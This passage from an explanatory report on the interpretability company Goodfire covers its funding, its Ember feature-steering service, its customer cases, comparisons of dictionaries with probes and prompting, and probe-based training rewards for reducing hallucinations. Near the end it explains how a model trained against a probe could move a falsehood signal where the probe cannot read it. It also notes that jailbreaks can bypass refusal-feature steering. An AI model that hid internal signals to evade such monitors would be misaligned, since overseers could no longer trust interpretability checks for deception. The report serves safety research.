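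Another commenter replied that all this amounted to saying that researchers do better safety work when they need not worry about profit. The commenter agreed, but wrote that this only helps people with another source of money, which safety research lacked. Apollo later moved some way towards Ho's position. According to *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, both Apollo and the research-tool maker Elicit began as non-profits and spun off for-profit companies because these could scale up. Critics of the essay's advice say that philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing too, and that grant-makers may soon be able to pay for much faster expansion.

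Goodfire's fundraising supports Ho's argument about speed. The company raised $207 million in a year and a half, which few interpretability groups outside the large AI companies could have expected from donors. Whether the money pays for safety is harder to judge, since Goodfire spends it on customers' models, biology and basic research. Its work for Prima Mente and the Mayo Clinic looks rather like the drift Hobbhahn described, away from the models most likely to be dangerous and towards those whose owners will pay. Ho would probably answer that this work also helps researchers understand other models. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview given after the Series A, he said that studying genomic, image and language models side by side teaches his researchers about neural networks in general.

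### What investors say they are buying

Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed, which led Goodfire's seed round, described interpretability as a "critical layer of the AI stack". Two rounds later, Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth wrote that Goodfire was building "the control layer" for modern AI systems, and pointed to its work in life sciences and financial services. Menlo Ventures predicted that AI would be everywhere and that people would not accept being governed by black boxes. Investors who think this way are betting on demand for interpretability from regulators, nervous customers or engineers who want to fix a model without retraining it.

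Investors were also backing the people at Goodfire. Glein and colleagues called the company the "center of gravity" of the field. Besides McGrath, it had hired Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research who pioneered sparse autoencoders for language models, and Nick Cammarata, who helped start the interpretability team at OpenAI. Work-Bench, an investor since the seed round, gave a more personal reason in *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability*: it had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed his previous company.

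Investors in an interpretability company can hope to own its market position and software, and to benefit from its staff while they stay, but nobody can own the published equations. Their reasons for investing are therefore consistent with the basic methods being free to all, provided that skill in applying them remains scarce. Those reasons are much harder to reconcile with the idea that interpretability as a whole gives no firm an advantage, because a supplier with no advantage over other suppliers would soon have to sell at cost.

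### The incentive to keep results private

A venture-funded company can lose business by publishing its research, whereas a non-profit loses nothing and usually pleases its donors. If Goodfire described a new training method in full, Resect AI or a team inside a frontier developer could adopt it, and customers would have less reason to pay Goodfire. The more a result helps customers, the stronger the reason to withhold it, so the results outsiders would most like to have are the most likely to stay private. This incentive is slightly weaker at Goodfire because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put the public purpose ahead of some profit, but that status does not oblige them to publish anything.

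Publishing also helps interpretability companies win customers and recruit researchers. Customers have to believe that the methods work, and a paper that other researchers can check is more persuasive than a sales pitch. Researchers who made their names in an open field may not want to join a company that keeps their work secret. Goodfire has continued to publish research since its Series B, including a paper on reducing hallucinations with interpretability. A company therefore has reason to publish enough to prove its skill and attract staff, while withholding the software, trained dictionaries and practical details that would let a competitor do the same job.

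Hobbhahn's comment suggests another way results can stay out of public view without anyone deciding to hide them. When a company's best researchers work on a customer's model, their findings are about the customer's property, and the customer may have its own reasons to keep them private. A drug developer that learns something new about a disease from studying its model will want a patent before anyone publishes a paper.

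### One supplier for rival developers

Anthropic owns part of Goodfire, and OpenAI has discussed both partnering with it and buying it. If both companies could use the same supplier, its tools would give neither a lasting advantage over the other. The supplier would have the advantage, as toolmakers do in Contreras and Vertinsky's account of the drug industry.

Rivals may also find it easier to deal with a supplier than with each other. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that the two companies dropped a plan to probe each other's models after it reached the contracts stage. Testing a competitor's model can reveal things the competitor would rather keep private. A supplier can promise each side confidentiality while its researchers still apply general lessons from one job to the next. Ho presents this breadth of experience as the main benefit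 of independence, since a team inside one developer mostly studies that developer's models.

Knowledge can therefore spread between competitors through the supplier, but only to a limited extent. Goodfire says that it works "deeply and selectively" and is taking on only a few partners for custom models, so some developers may not be able to hire it. Each client also keeps the results specific to its own model, such as a dictionary of the model's features. The arrangement lasts only while the supplier stays independent. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Anthropic would have helped finance a company that then belonged to its closest competitor.

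Investors who want a "layer" under all AI development need many developers to use it, so they have a commercial reason to keep Goodfire selling to competing developers. A high enough bid from one developer can change their minds, and $5 billion might have been close to enough.

### What a valuation is evidence of

A start-up's valuation is a forecast that allows for a large chance of failure. Suppose an investor in Goodfire's Series B wants a return of 20 per cent a year and expects to sell after seven years. Money growing at that rate multiplies by about 3.6, so Goodfire must be worth about $4.5 billion on average at the end, ignoring any new shares it sells in between. A 50 per cent chance of being worth $9 billion and otherwise nothing gives that average, and so does a 10 per cent chance of $45 billion. Two investors could therefore pay the same price even if one thinks Goodfire has a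 50 per cent chance of success and the other thinks it has a 10 per cent chance.

The price shows that investors expect some interpretability company to make large profits, which requires having something that customers want and competitors cannot easily copy. This is evidence against the broadest form of the premise that interpretability research is pre-competitive, and it is stronger evidence than a chief executive's stated intention to compete.

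Investment is poor evidence that the methods work. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire promised users that they could "precisely shape" a model's behaviours. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, said in a Sequoia interview that the company could steer models reasonably well in certain situations but had not yet "cracked" precise edits that leave a model usable and free of unintended side effects, so investors had paid for the prospect of such edits. A company can also make money from methods that are no better than cheaper ones, if customers want an explanation to show a regulator or are reassured by having one.

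Experts disagree about the research that drew Altman to Goodfire. He was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, who argued in a 2026 post that researchers have misread the apparent tangle of concepts inside neural networks. Cammarata re-examined a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken such neurons as a sign that unrelated concepts share space in a network. Cammarata argued that this one detects a V shape that cars and cats have in common.

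According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, one researcher called the post a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety theory non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. If Hilton is right, a buyer at a $5 billion valuation would be paying mostly for what Goodfire's researchers might discover later.

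## Feature steering and other interpretability products

The public could first talk to a steered model in May 2024, when Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online for about a day. Its researchers had trained a dictionary on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models, and found a feature that activated whenever text or an image referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. They turned the feature up far beyond its usual strength, and the model began to mention the bridge in almost every answer. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic had not retrained the model or prompted it to talk about bridges.

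Golden Gate Claude was a free chatbot steered to fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it had little practical use. In December 2024 Goodfire launched Ember, a commercial service that let customers steer features of their own choosing.

### How Ember worked

Goodfire hosted the models, and customers sent requests over the internet and paid by the token. The service offered two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Goodfire named the Japanese technology company Rakuten and the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early partners.

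For each model, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from an intermediate layer, using real chatbot conversations. According to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the company then removed about 3.5 per cent of the features for the larger model and 30 per cent for the smaller one. Some of the removed features were harmful, mostly relating to graphic descriptions of crimes, and others were dead, meaning they never activated. Goodfire also found that small, very sparse dictionaries were better for steering, while larger ones were probably better for classifying text. Because Ember sold both uses, any one dictionary was a compromise between them.

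Goodfire's *Quickstart* takes a new customer through the service. The customer starts with a "variant", a list of edits applied to the unchanged model, and then looks for features to add. Feature Search returns features whose labels match a query such as "talk like a pirate". Contrastive Search takes two sets of example conversations, one with the wanted behaviour and one without, and finds the features that differ most between them. Auto Steer needs only a short description of the wanted behaviour. It writes its own contrasting examples, finds features that distinguish them, tunes their strengths and returns a short list of edits, as an outside user explained in *Mind the Coherence Gap*. Customers could also see which features were active on each word of a conversation, and save a variant as a small text file.

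Customers could also set rules based on feature activations, which made the service more useful. In Goodfire's own example, the model talks like a pirate only while a whale feature's activation is above 0.75. Another rule stops the model mid-answer when a feature activates too strongly. The serious use was defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. A customer could strengthen the refusal feature only when the activations looked like a jailbreak, so that the model didn't decline everything. Goodfire tested this on a standard set of jailbreak prompts and reported much greater resistance with no loss of performance. A jailbreak that doesn't activate the triggering feature bypasses this defense.

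### A steering rule in small numbers

Suppose a layer's activation has only three numbers, and it is $\mathbf{x} = (0.9,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)$ when the model is about to write the first word of an answer about whales. The whale feature has the direction (1, 0, 0), and the pirate feature has the direction $\mathbf{w} = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$. Assume for simplicity that the dictionary computes a feature's value as the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. The whale feature's value is then 0.9, and the pirate feature's value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

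The customer's rule is to raise the pirate feature by 0.4 whenever the whale feature is above 0.75. It is, so the service adds 0.4 times the pirate direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = (0.9,\ 0.2,\ 0.1) + 0.4 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.9,\ 0.44,\ 0.42)$$

The pirate feature now reads 0.6. The whale feature still reads 0.9, because the two directions are at right angles.

Suppose the model has to choose between "The" and "Ahoy". Its later layers score "The" as five times the first number plus five times the second, and "Ahoy" as ten times the second plus ten times the third. Steering raises the score for "The" from 5.5 to 6.7 and the score for "Ahoy" from 3.0 to 8.6. The model makes each word's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score, so at a steering strength of 0.4 the chance of "Ahoy" rises from about 8 per cent to 87 per cent. It would be 20 per cent at a strength of 0.1 and 43 per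 cent at 0.2. The size of the edit is proportional to the strength, but most of the change in behaviour happens over a fairly narrow range of strengths.

Goodfire saw something similar in Llama 3.3 70B when it strengthened a pirate feature and asked about the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 0.4 a few pirate phrases appeared, and at about 0.5 the whole style changed. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many were wrong, and the model gave astronomical quantities in knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false. Claude's grades for the answers stayed high throughout because Goodfire had asked it to judge coherence and pirate style, not factual accuracy.

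Goodfire did not know how steering damages a model's recall of facts. The small example suggests one way it could happen. The edit was meant to affect only pirate talk, but it also raised the score of "The" from 5.5 to 6.7, because that score depends on the second number too. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and many later computations use them, including any that recall facts such as the size of a galaxy.

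### Why steering needs the weights

Every step in that calculation requires access to the activation in the middle of the network. The seller has to read (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), replace it with (0.9, 0.44, 0.42), and run the remaining layers on the new values. A customer of a closed model only sends and receives text, so it cannot read or replace the activation. Training the dictionary also requires access to activations. Goodfire could build Ember on Llama because Meta had published the weights, but it would have needed Anthropic's permission to build it on Claude.

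The developer of a closed model could offer steering without releasing the weights. Customers would send a feature number and a strength with each prompt, and the developer would run the model. As of December 2026 no frontier developer appears to sell this as a regular product, though one could be doing it for selected customers. Developers have some reason not to, because a customer who can raise the refusal feature can also lower it, and steering may make the answers worse in ways the customer doesn't notice, as in the galaxy test. Customers can also already change a model's behaviour more simply by writing instructions in the prompt.

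Users of open-weight models can also steer features without a company like Goodfire. In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeated Anthropic's demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge, using a dictionary that other researchers had published. The feature came from Neuronpedia, a public website for sharing interpretability results. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide describes a free service much like Ember, in which a user picks a model, searches for a feature and moves a slider.

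### What customers paid for the interpretability layer

Ember's prices give a rough idea of how much customers valued interpretability on top of the model itself. During the closed beta, Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* listed the 8B model at $0.18 per million tokens and the 70B model at $0.88, counting both input and output tokens. LMMarketCap's *Together AI Pricing* lists the same prices for both models in 2026 at Together AI, an ordinary hosting company. If Together charged the same during the beta, Goodfire was charging nothing extra for the dictionary.

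By 2025 Goodfire had roughly doubled its prices, to $0.35 and $1.90, according to a profile by Contrary Research, a venture firm's research arm. The table compares the 70B price with those of four ordinary hosts. The hosts' prices come from Lambda's *The Lowest Cost AI Inference Anywhere*, Groq's announcement that it had added the model, Cerebras' *Exploration Tier Details* (2025), and, for Together, LLM Stats' *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*. Most hosts charge different rates for input and output, so the average assumes equal amounts of each.

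| Host | Date | Input / output, per million tokens | Average | Ember's extra charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | early 2025 | $0.12 / $0.30 | $0.21 | $1.69 |
| Groq | December 2024 | $0.59 / $0.79 | $0.69 | $1.21 |
| Together | December 2025 | $0.88 / $0.88 | $0.88 | $1.02 |
| Cerebras | August 2025 | $0.85 / $1.20 | $1.02 | $0.88 |

By this comparison, customers paid about $0.90 to $1.70 per million tokens for the interpretability layer on the larger model and about $0.17 to $0.32 on the 8B model. Ember cost about twice as much as a typical host and up to nine times as much as the cheapest.

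Part of the extra charge covered Goodfire's costs. It had to run a dictionary alongside the model and apply each customer's edits, and a small service cannot spread its hardware costs as widely as a large host can. Contrary Research reports that Goodfire limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute, when Cerebras allowed 300,000. A customer who ran the 70B model at Goodfire's limit continuously for thirty days would use 2.16 billion tokens and pay about $4,100, of which roughly $2,200 would be for interpretability by the Together comparison. Unless Goodfire raised the limit, that customer would pay less than $50,000 a year in total. The list price also does not show how many people paid it.

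### Rakuten, the Arc Institute and Prima Mente

Goodfire has published detailed accounts of work for three organisations, and none of them used it to steer a model's output.

Rakuten wanted to remove personal names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent before other systems processed them, but it would not train a detector on its customers' real data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how a joint team trained a detector on messages generated by a language model, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. The team ran Llama 3.1 8B as a "sidecar", a small model that works beside the main one and never answers the user. They passed its activations through a dictionary of 32,768 features and trained a probe on those features to label each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or none.

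The probe detected personal data with an F1 score of 96 per cent. F1 combines the share of real items a detector finds with the share of the items it flags that are correct. The same Llama model scored 51 per cent when the team asked it directly to find personal data. Larger models did about as well as the probe but cost between 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) and 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much. Rakuten deployed the probe.

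The team also tried the conventional approach of fine-tuning DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the invented messages. On the real data, DeBERTa found as many items as the probe when a detector had to mark each item's exact boundaries, and more when marking half the item was enough. Goodfire conceded that in some settings customers should not use probes at all. It argues that a company already running a sidecar can add another probe for almost nothing, while each new task for a fine-tuned model requires more training or another model. That argument is sensible if a company has many things to detect, but weak if it has only one.

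The sales version, Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, omits the comparison with DeBERTa and promises "best-in-class recall". DeBERTa equalled or beat the probe on recall, which is the share of real items found. The sales version also puts the savings at 15–500 times, up from the earlier 10–500 times.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports training a dictionary on the model's 26th layer and comparing its features with a large set of biological annotations. Some features matched the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others matched viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *Nature* published the Evo 2 research as *Genome modelling and design across all domains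 of life with Evo 2* (2026).

Other people can check this case because the Arc Institute released the model. *Evo 2*, the institute's update on the model's first year, reports more than 88,000 downloads from GitHub alone. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tested dictionaries on Evo 2 and found their features easier to interpret than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 comparisons. The result is therefore fairly solid, but it mostly concerns biology that scientists already knew. A feature that matches a textbook annotation is good evidence that the dictionary reads the model correctly. A drug company would be paying for the features that match no textbook annotation, which are much harder to verify.

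Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, wanted to know what its model Pleiades was responding to when it detected Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine features accounted for most of the model's predictions, and that all nine tracked the length of the fragments. Researchers already used fragment length to look for cancer, but nobody had studied it systematically for Alzheimer's.

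Goodfire's team then built a far simpler test that used fragment length and no neural network. They started with 2,478 candidate features, seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful. On 25 people from a separate group, the simple test had an AUROC of 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5. Earlier studies had used chemical marks on the DNA and the types of cells it came from, and tests based on these signals scored 0.55 and 0.54, respectively. A test that combined all three signals scored 0.84.

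These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 25 people. If about half were patients, there were only some 156 pairs to rank, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95. The interval for the chemical marks runs from 0.29 to 0.79, so the two overlap considerably. Goodfire's researchers called the work an early proof of concept and warned that fragment length might reflect how the hospitals collected the samples rather than the disease. On its *Life Sciences* page, however, Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a model of this kind. The trade magazine GEN wrote that Pleiades had demonstrated a new class of biomarkers.

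Seller-reported cases like these are good evidence that customers exist and have put the product to real use. Rakuten staff co-wrote the research post, so Goodfire is unlikely to have invented the deployment. The awkward details are probably the most reliable, because Goodfire had no commercial reason to volunteer that a small fine-tuned model did as well as its probe. But Goodfire chose which projects to write about, and the three published cases would look the same if seven other customers had got nothing useful. The accounts of Rakuten and Prima Mente also omit the price, so a reader cannot tell whether either customer got good value.

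### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire also applied steering to images. In May 2025 it released Paint with Ember, which divided an image into a grid of 256 squares and let users paint concepts onto them, choosing from 10,240 features. Contrary Research describes it as a tool for making and editing images.

In February 2026 Goodfire marked the public Ember service's interface and API as "deprecated", a software term for something that a company no longer supports and that users should stop relying on. Goodfire had released its dictionaries in early 2025, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, and researchers can still use one of them to steer the 70B model through Neuronpedia, as Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* explains.

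By then the company was working mainly with "design partners", early customers who help shape a product while they use it. Notes to an interview with two Goodfire employees, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, single out companies that build models for robotics and simulated worlds as especially interesting partners. Projects with design partners can easily run to seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Goodfire's Dan Balsam. A project of that size brings in as much as one Ember customer buying tokens at the limit would in twenty years.

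In 2026, Goodfire launched Silico, a research agent that began as an internal tool. It costs companies $1,000 a month per user, and Goodfire plans cheaper access for safety researchers. The research firm Verdantix lists one version that individual researchers can download to a Mac and another that companies can install on their own computers. With the second version, a company can study a valuable private model without sending its weights elsewhere.

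Goodfire has become more interested in training and has developed a method it calls predictive data debugging. The method estimates which concepts a set of training data will alter, so that the customer can remove bad examples before training. Balsam told the podcast that he was fairly optimistic about monitoring AI systems, but that developers would ultimately have to control what models learn during training.

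Silico is much harder to call pre-competitive than Ember was. Ember combined a dictionary and a model that anyone could download, and Goodfire charged mostly for convenience. Silico customers study their own models on their own hardware and don't have to show anyone the results. Goodfire also sells Silico as a way to get better models, telling customers in *Build AI models the way you write software* that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". Policy researchers who worry about capability spillover treat that possibility as a reason not to share interpretability with a rival.

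## Experiments on whether interpretability beats cheaper methods

Goodfire tells Silico's customers that interpretability makes models more capable. Good interpretability tools give a company a real advantage only if nothing cheaper has the same effect. If a sentence in the prompt or ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on examples) works as well, a dictionary is worth little, however much it cost to train. Goodfire's work for Rakuten, where a small fine-tuned model found as much personal data as the probe, suggests this can happen. Researchers have compared dictionaries with cheaper methods more carefully since 2024, and in most of the comparisons the cheaper method did at least as well.

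### Steering compared with a written instruction

After Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic tested whether steering could be useful. For *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), its researchers chose 29 of the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or politics, and turned each up and down on a scale from −20 to 20. At each setting, they gave the model multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and of bias.

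The model's knowledge scores held up reasonably well when features were steered between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range. The same limits applied to all 29 features. Within them, some features did what their labels suggested. Turning up a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while the feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9 per cent. A feature that activates on discussions of gender bias made the model's answers more biased about both gender and age.

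These surprises arose because the researchers had labelled each feature by the text that activates it, and raising a feature does not necessarily produce more of that text or the attitude it seems to express. Turning up two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives did lower bias scores in all nine categories tested, without much loss of knowledge. However, in a comparison the researchers described as preliminary, prompts shifted the model's political answers about as strongly and as selectively as steering did.

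Refusal is a harder test because a company might pay for it. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. Steering made the model refuse more safe requests and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores. Goodfire reported no such loss when it steered Llama only on prompts that looked like jailbreaks, which suggests that steering does less damage when used rarely.

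AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, put many methods through the same test. It gives a model an ordinary instruction and a concept to work into the answer, such as baseball. A second language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

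$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. A fluent answer that is full of references to baseball but ignores the instruction would get 1.33 from an ordinary average, but it scores 0 under this rule. The rule is sensible because Golden Gate Claude showed how easy it is to insert a concept into a model's answers if they don't have to be useful.

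Wu and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 2 models with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. On the 9-billion-weight model, a written instruction to include a given concept scored about 1.07 out of 2. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, scored about 0.6, and steering with sparse autoencoder features scored less than 0.2.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They suspected that the features had been badly chosen and labelled. A language model had written the original labels from text that activated each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their own posts. They treated each feature as a crude detector and checked which tag it predicted best. After discarding features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, they kept the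 50 best matches for each site. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, where AxBench had used one value for all of them.

With these changes, features from several of the sites steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. A random sample of 100 features with the old labels steered about as badly as before, so the improvement came from the selection and labelling.

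The comparison with LoRA is skewed in the dictionary's favour. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from AxBench, which used other concepts, and tested steering only on concepts for which they had already found a good feature. A customer usually wants a particular behaviour, which the dictionary may not represent well. Even on the chosen concepts, prompting did better than steering. They call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage", which makes it less useful in production, and recommend it mainly to researchers who want to check that a feature's label is accurate.

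The 2026 result therefore overturns the claim that dictionary features can hardly steer at all, but prompting still works better. Steering may still be worthwhile where an instruction wouldn't work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gives the example of steering a model so that it doesn't treat a conversation as a test. Telling the model in the prompt that it isn't being tested could easily have the opposite effect.

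### Detecting concepts with and without a dictionary

AxBench also tested whether each method could detect a concept in text. The best methods included one of the simplest, called difference-in-means, which averages the activations on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that do not:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{without}}$$

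The researcher scores a new text by taking the dot product of its activations with $\mathbf{v}$. The method needs some labelled examples but no further training. Its average AUROC was about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for sparse autoencoder features with their automatic labels.

Dictionaries might still be better when examples are few or unreliable, because a classifier trained on such examples could learn the wrong pattern. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested this idea on a range of difficult datasets. Dictionary-based classifiers did better than simpler ones on some datasets, but combining the two kinds did not consistently beat combining simple classifiers alone.

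The result that changed the most minds came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope and so had good reason to want dictionaries to work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks. They chose this task because they expected dictionaries to have an advantage. A probe on raw activations can use thousands of numbers and might learn accidental quirks of its training data, so a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should handle unfamiliar prompts better.

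The researchers trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A classifier that used the single best dictionary feature could not fit the training data. A classifier that used about twenty features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

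The team then trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, and it was also worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore lost information that the task needed. Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe on the original activations adds up many smaller clues, including some the dictionary drops. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the dictionary was flawed or the model had no such concept.

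Dictionaries did help in one way, by showing the team that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in trivial ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. A classifier could use these differences to separate the prompts without detecting harmfulness. The researchers fixed the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They thought they might have found the problem by other means given more time.

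After these results, the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it, though it expected to keep using dictionaries to investigate puzzling behaviour. The method that worked best was an ordinary probe, which anyone with access to the activations and some labelled examples can make. A company that sells detection can still charge for doing this well, but it can't expect a large private dictionary to keep competitors out.

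### Turning a probe into a training reward

In February 2026 Goodfire published *Features as Rewards*, in which Prasad, Watts and colleagues made more ambitious use of probes. They used the probes to train Gemma 3 12B, another open-weight Google model, to make fewer false factual claims (hallucinations).

Goodfire used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a scoring system scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the result. Checking a long answer about history means looking up dozens of separate claims, and each lookup by a strong model with web search costs money. Goodfire used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model, to label a set of examples, then trained probes to imitate its judgements cheaply.

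The system works in five steps.

1. A probe reads Gemma's activations as it answers a question and marks each factual claim.
2. Another probe estimates the chance that each claim is false.
3. When that estimate is high enough, Gemma gets the claim back in a separate conversation and must maintain it, retract it or correct it.
4. One of two further probes scores the reply. One learned from examples of good retractions and the other from examples of good corrections.
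5. Reinforcement learning changes Gemma's weights to make well-scored replies more common.

The probe's score $p$ is only part of the reward. An unmodified Gemma also judges whether the reply is legible and whether it has real content, and the system multiplies the three:

$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{substance} \times p$$

Multiplying the scores prevents a nonsensical reply from earning a high reward just because the probe rates it highly. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a garbled reply that gets 0.9 from the probe but 0.2 for legibility earns at most 0.18, while a correction that gets 0.6 from the probe and full marks for legibility and relevance earns 0.6. Retracting a claim is easier to learn than correcting it, so Goodfire also added a constraint that pushed Gemma towards three corrections for every two retractions.

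### Where the 58 per cent reduction came from

Goodfire reports that the finished system made 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Of every 100 hallucinations the original would have made, training alone removed 10. The system also inserted retractions and corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which prevented another 35 by leading Gemma to make fewer false claims in the rest of the text. The corrections themselves resolved a further 13, leaving 42.

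The headline figure is therefore for a model that ran with probes beside it, wrote 32 candidate replies to each suspect claim and kept the one that scored best. The trained weights alone would give the 10 per cent reduction. The original Gemma, with the same probes and corrections but without the training, achieved a reduction of roughly 31 per cent. Training increased that considerably, mostly by improving the corrections.

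The fairest test of the internal signal compared it with simply asking the model. Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 replies to each suspect claim, then picked the best one using either their probes or Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. The probes chose successful replies nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that it doesn't express when asked. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels and Gemma's self-grading was not, so part of the gap may come from the labels. A small judge model fine-tuned on the same labels would have been a stronger baseline.

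Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, against an estimated $344,064 for having Gemini check every reply with web search. Gemini still had to label the examples for the probes, and the cost comparison doesn't show whether Gemini's own rewards would have produced a better model. Even so, a ninety-fold saving could make possible some kinds of training that would otherwise be too expensive.

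Goodfire also checked whether the training had harmed the model in other ways. The trained Gemma made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not improved by saying less. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed, though one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's in 50.9 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance. Text occasionally broke down when the system inserted many corrections into one answer.

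Gemini provided the training labels and the final grades, using much the same instructions for each. The probes would therefore have learned any mistake that Gemini makes consistently, and Gemini would have graded it as correct. Goodfire audited samples by hand to guard against this.

This is the best evidence so far that interpretability can improve a model more cheaply than the usual methods. It doesn't strengthen the case for dictionary learning, since the whole system uses probes. It also makes interpretability harder to regard as pure safety research, because reducing hallucinations, like training on human feedback, makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

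### Whether training teaches a model to evade the detector

This line of work alarmed many AI safety researchers, some of whom call it "the most forbidden technique". They worry that a model trained to stop triggering a detector may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

Training a model to lower a probe's reading can hide a signal from the probe without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the probe reads only the first, and the activation is (0.9, 0.1) whenever the model is about to state something false. The probe reads 0.9, and training penalises high readings. The model could lower the reading by no longer making false statements. It could also keep making them and move the signal to the second number, giving (0.1, 0.9), while its later layers learn to read it from there. The probe would then read 0.1.

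This matters most to people who want to reserve interpretability for a final check, in which developers train a model by other means and then look inside it for signs of deception. A clean result is informative because training never aimed at it. If developers routinely trained on internal signals, an outside inspector could not tell a well-behaved model from one that had only learned to give clean readings. Two states that agreed to verify each other's models by reporting one probe's reading would have the same problem. By training on internal signals, a company could damage a safety tool that its competitors and governments rely on, even if it had published everything it knew about interpretability.

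In the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath accepts that naive training against a probe fails in the way critics describe. Goodfire's first answer was to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model under training writes a reply, and the copy reads it and produces the activations that the probe scores. In the example above, the trained model would gain nothing by moving the signal from the first number to the second, because the probe doesn't read its activations. It can raise its reward only by writing different text. It could still find text that produces misleading activations in the copy, which is one reason for the legibility score.

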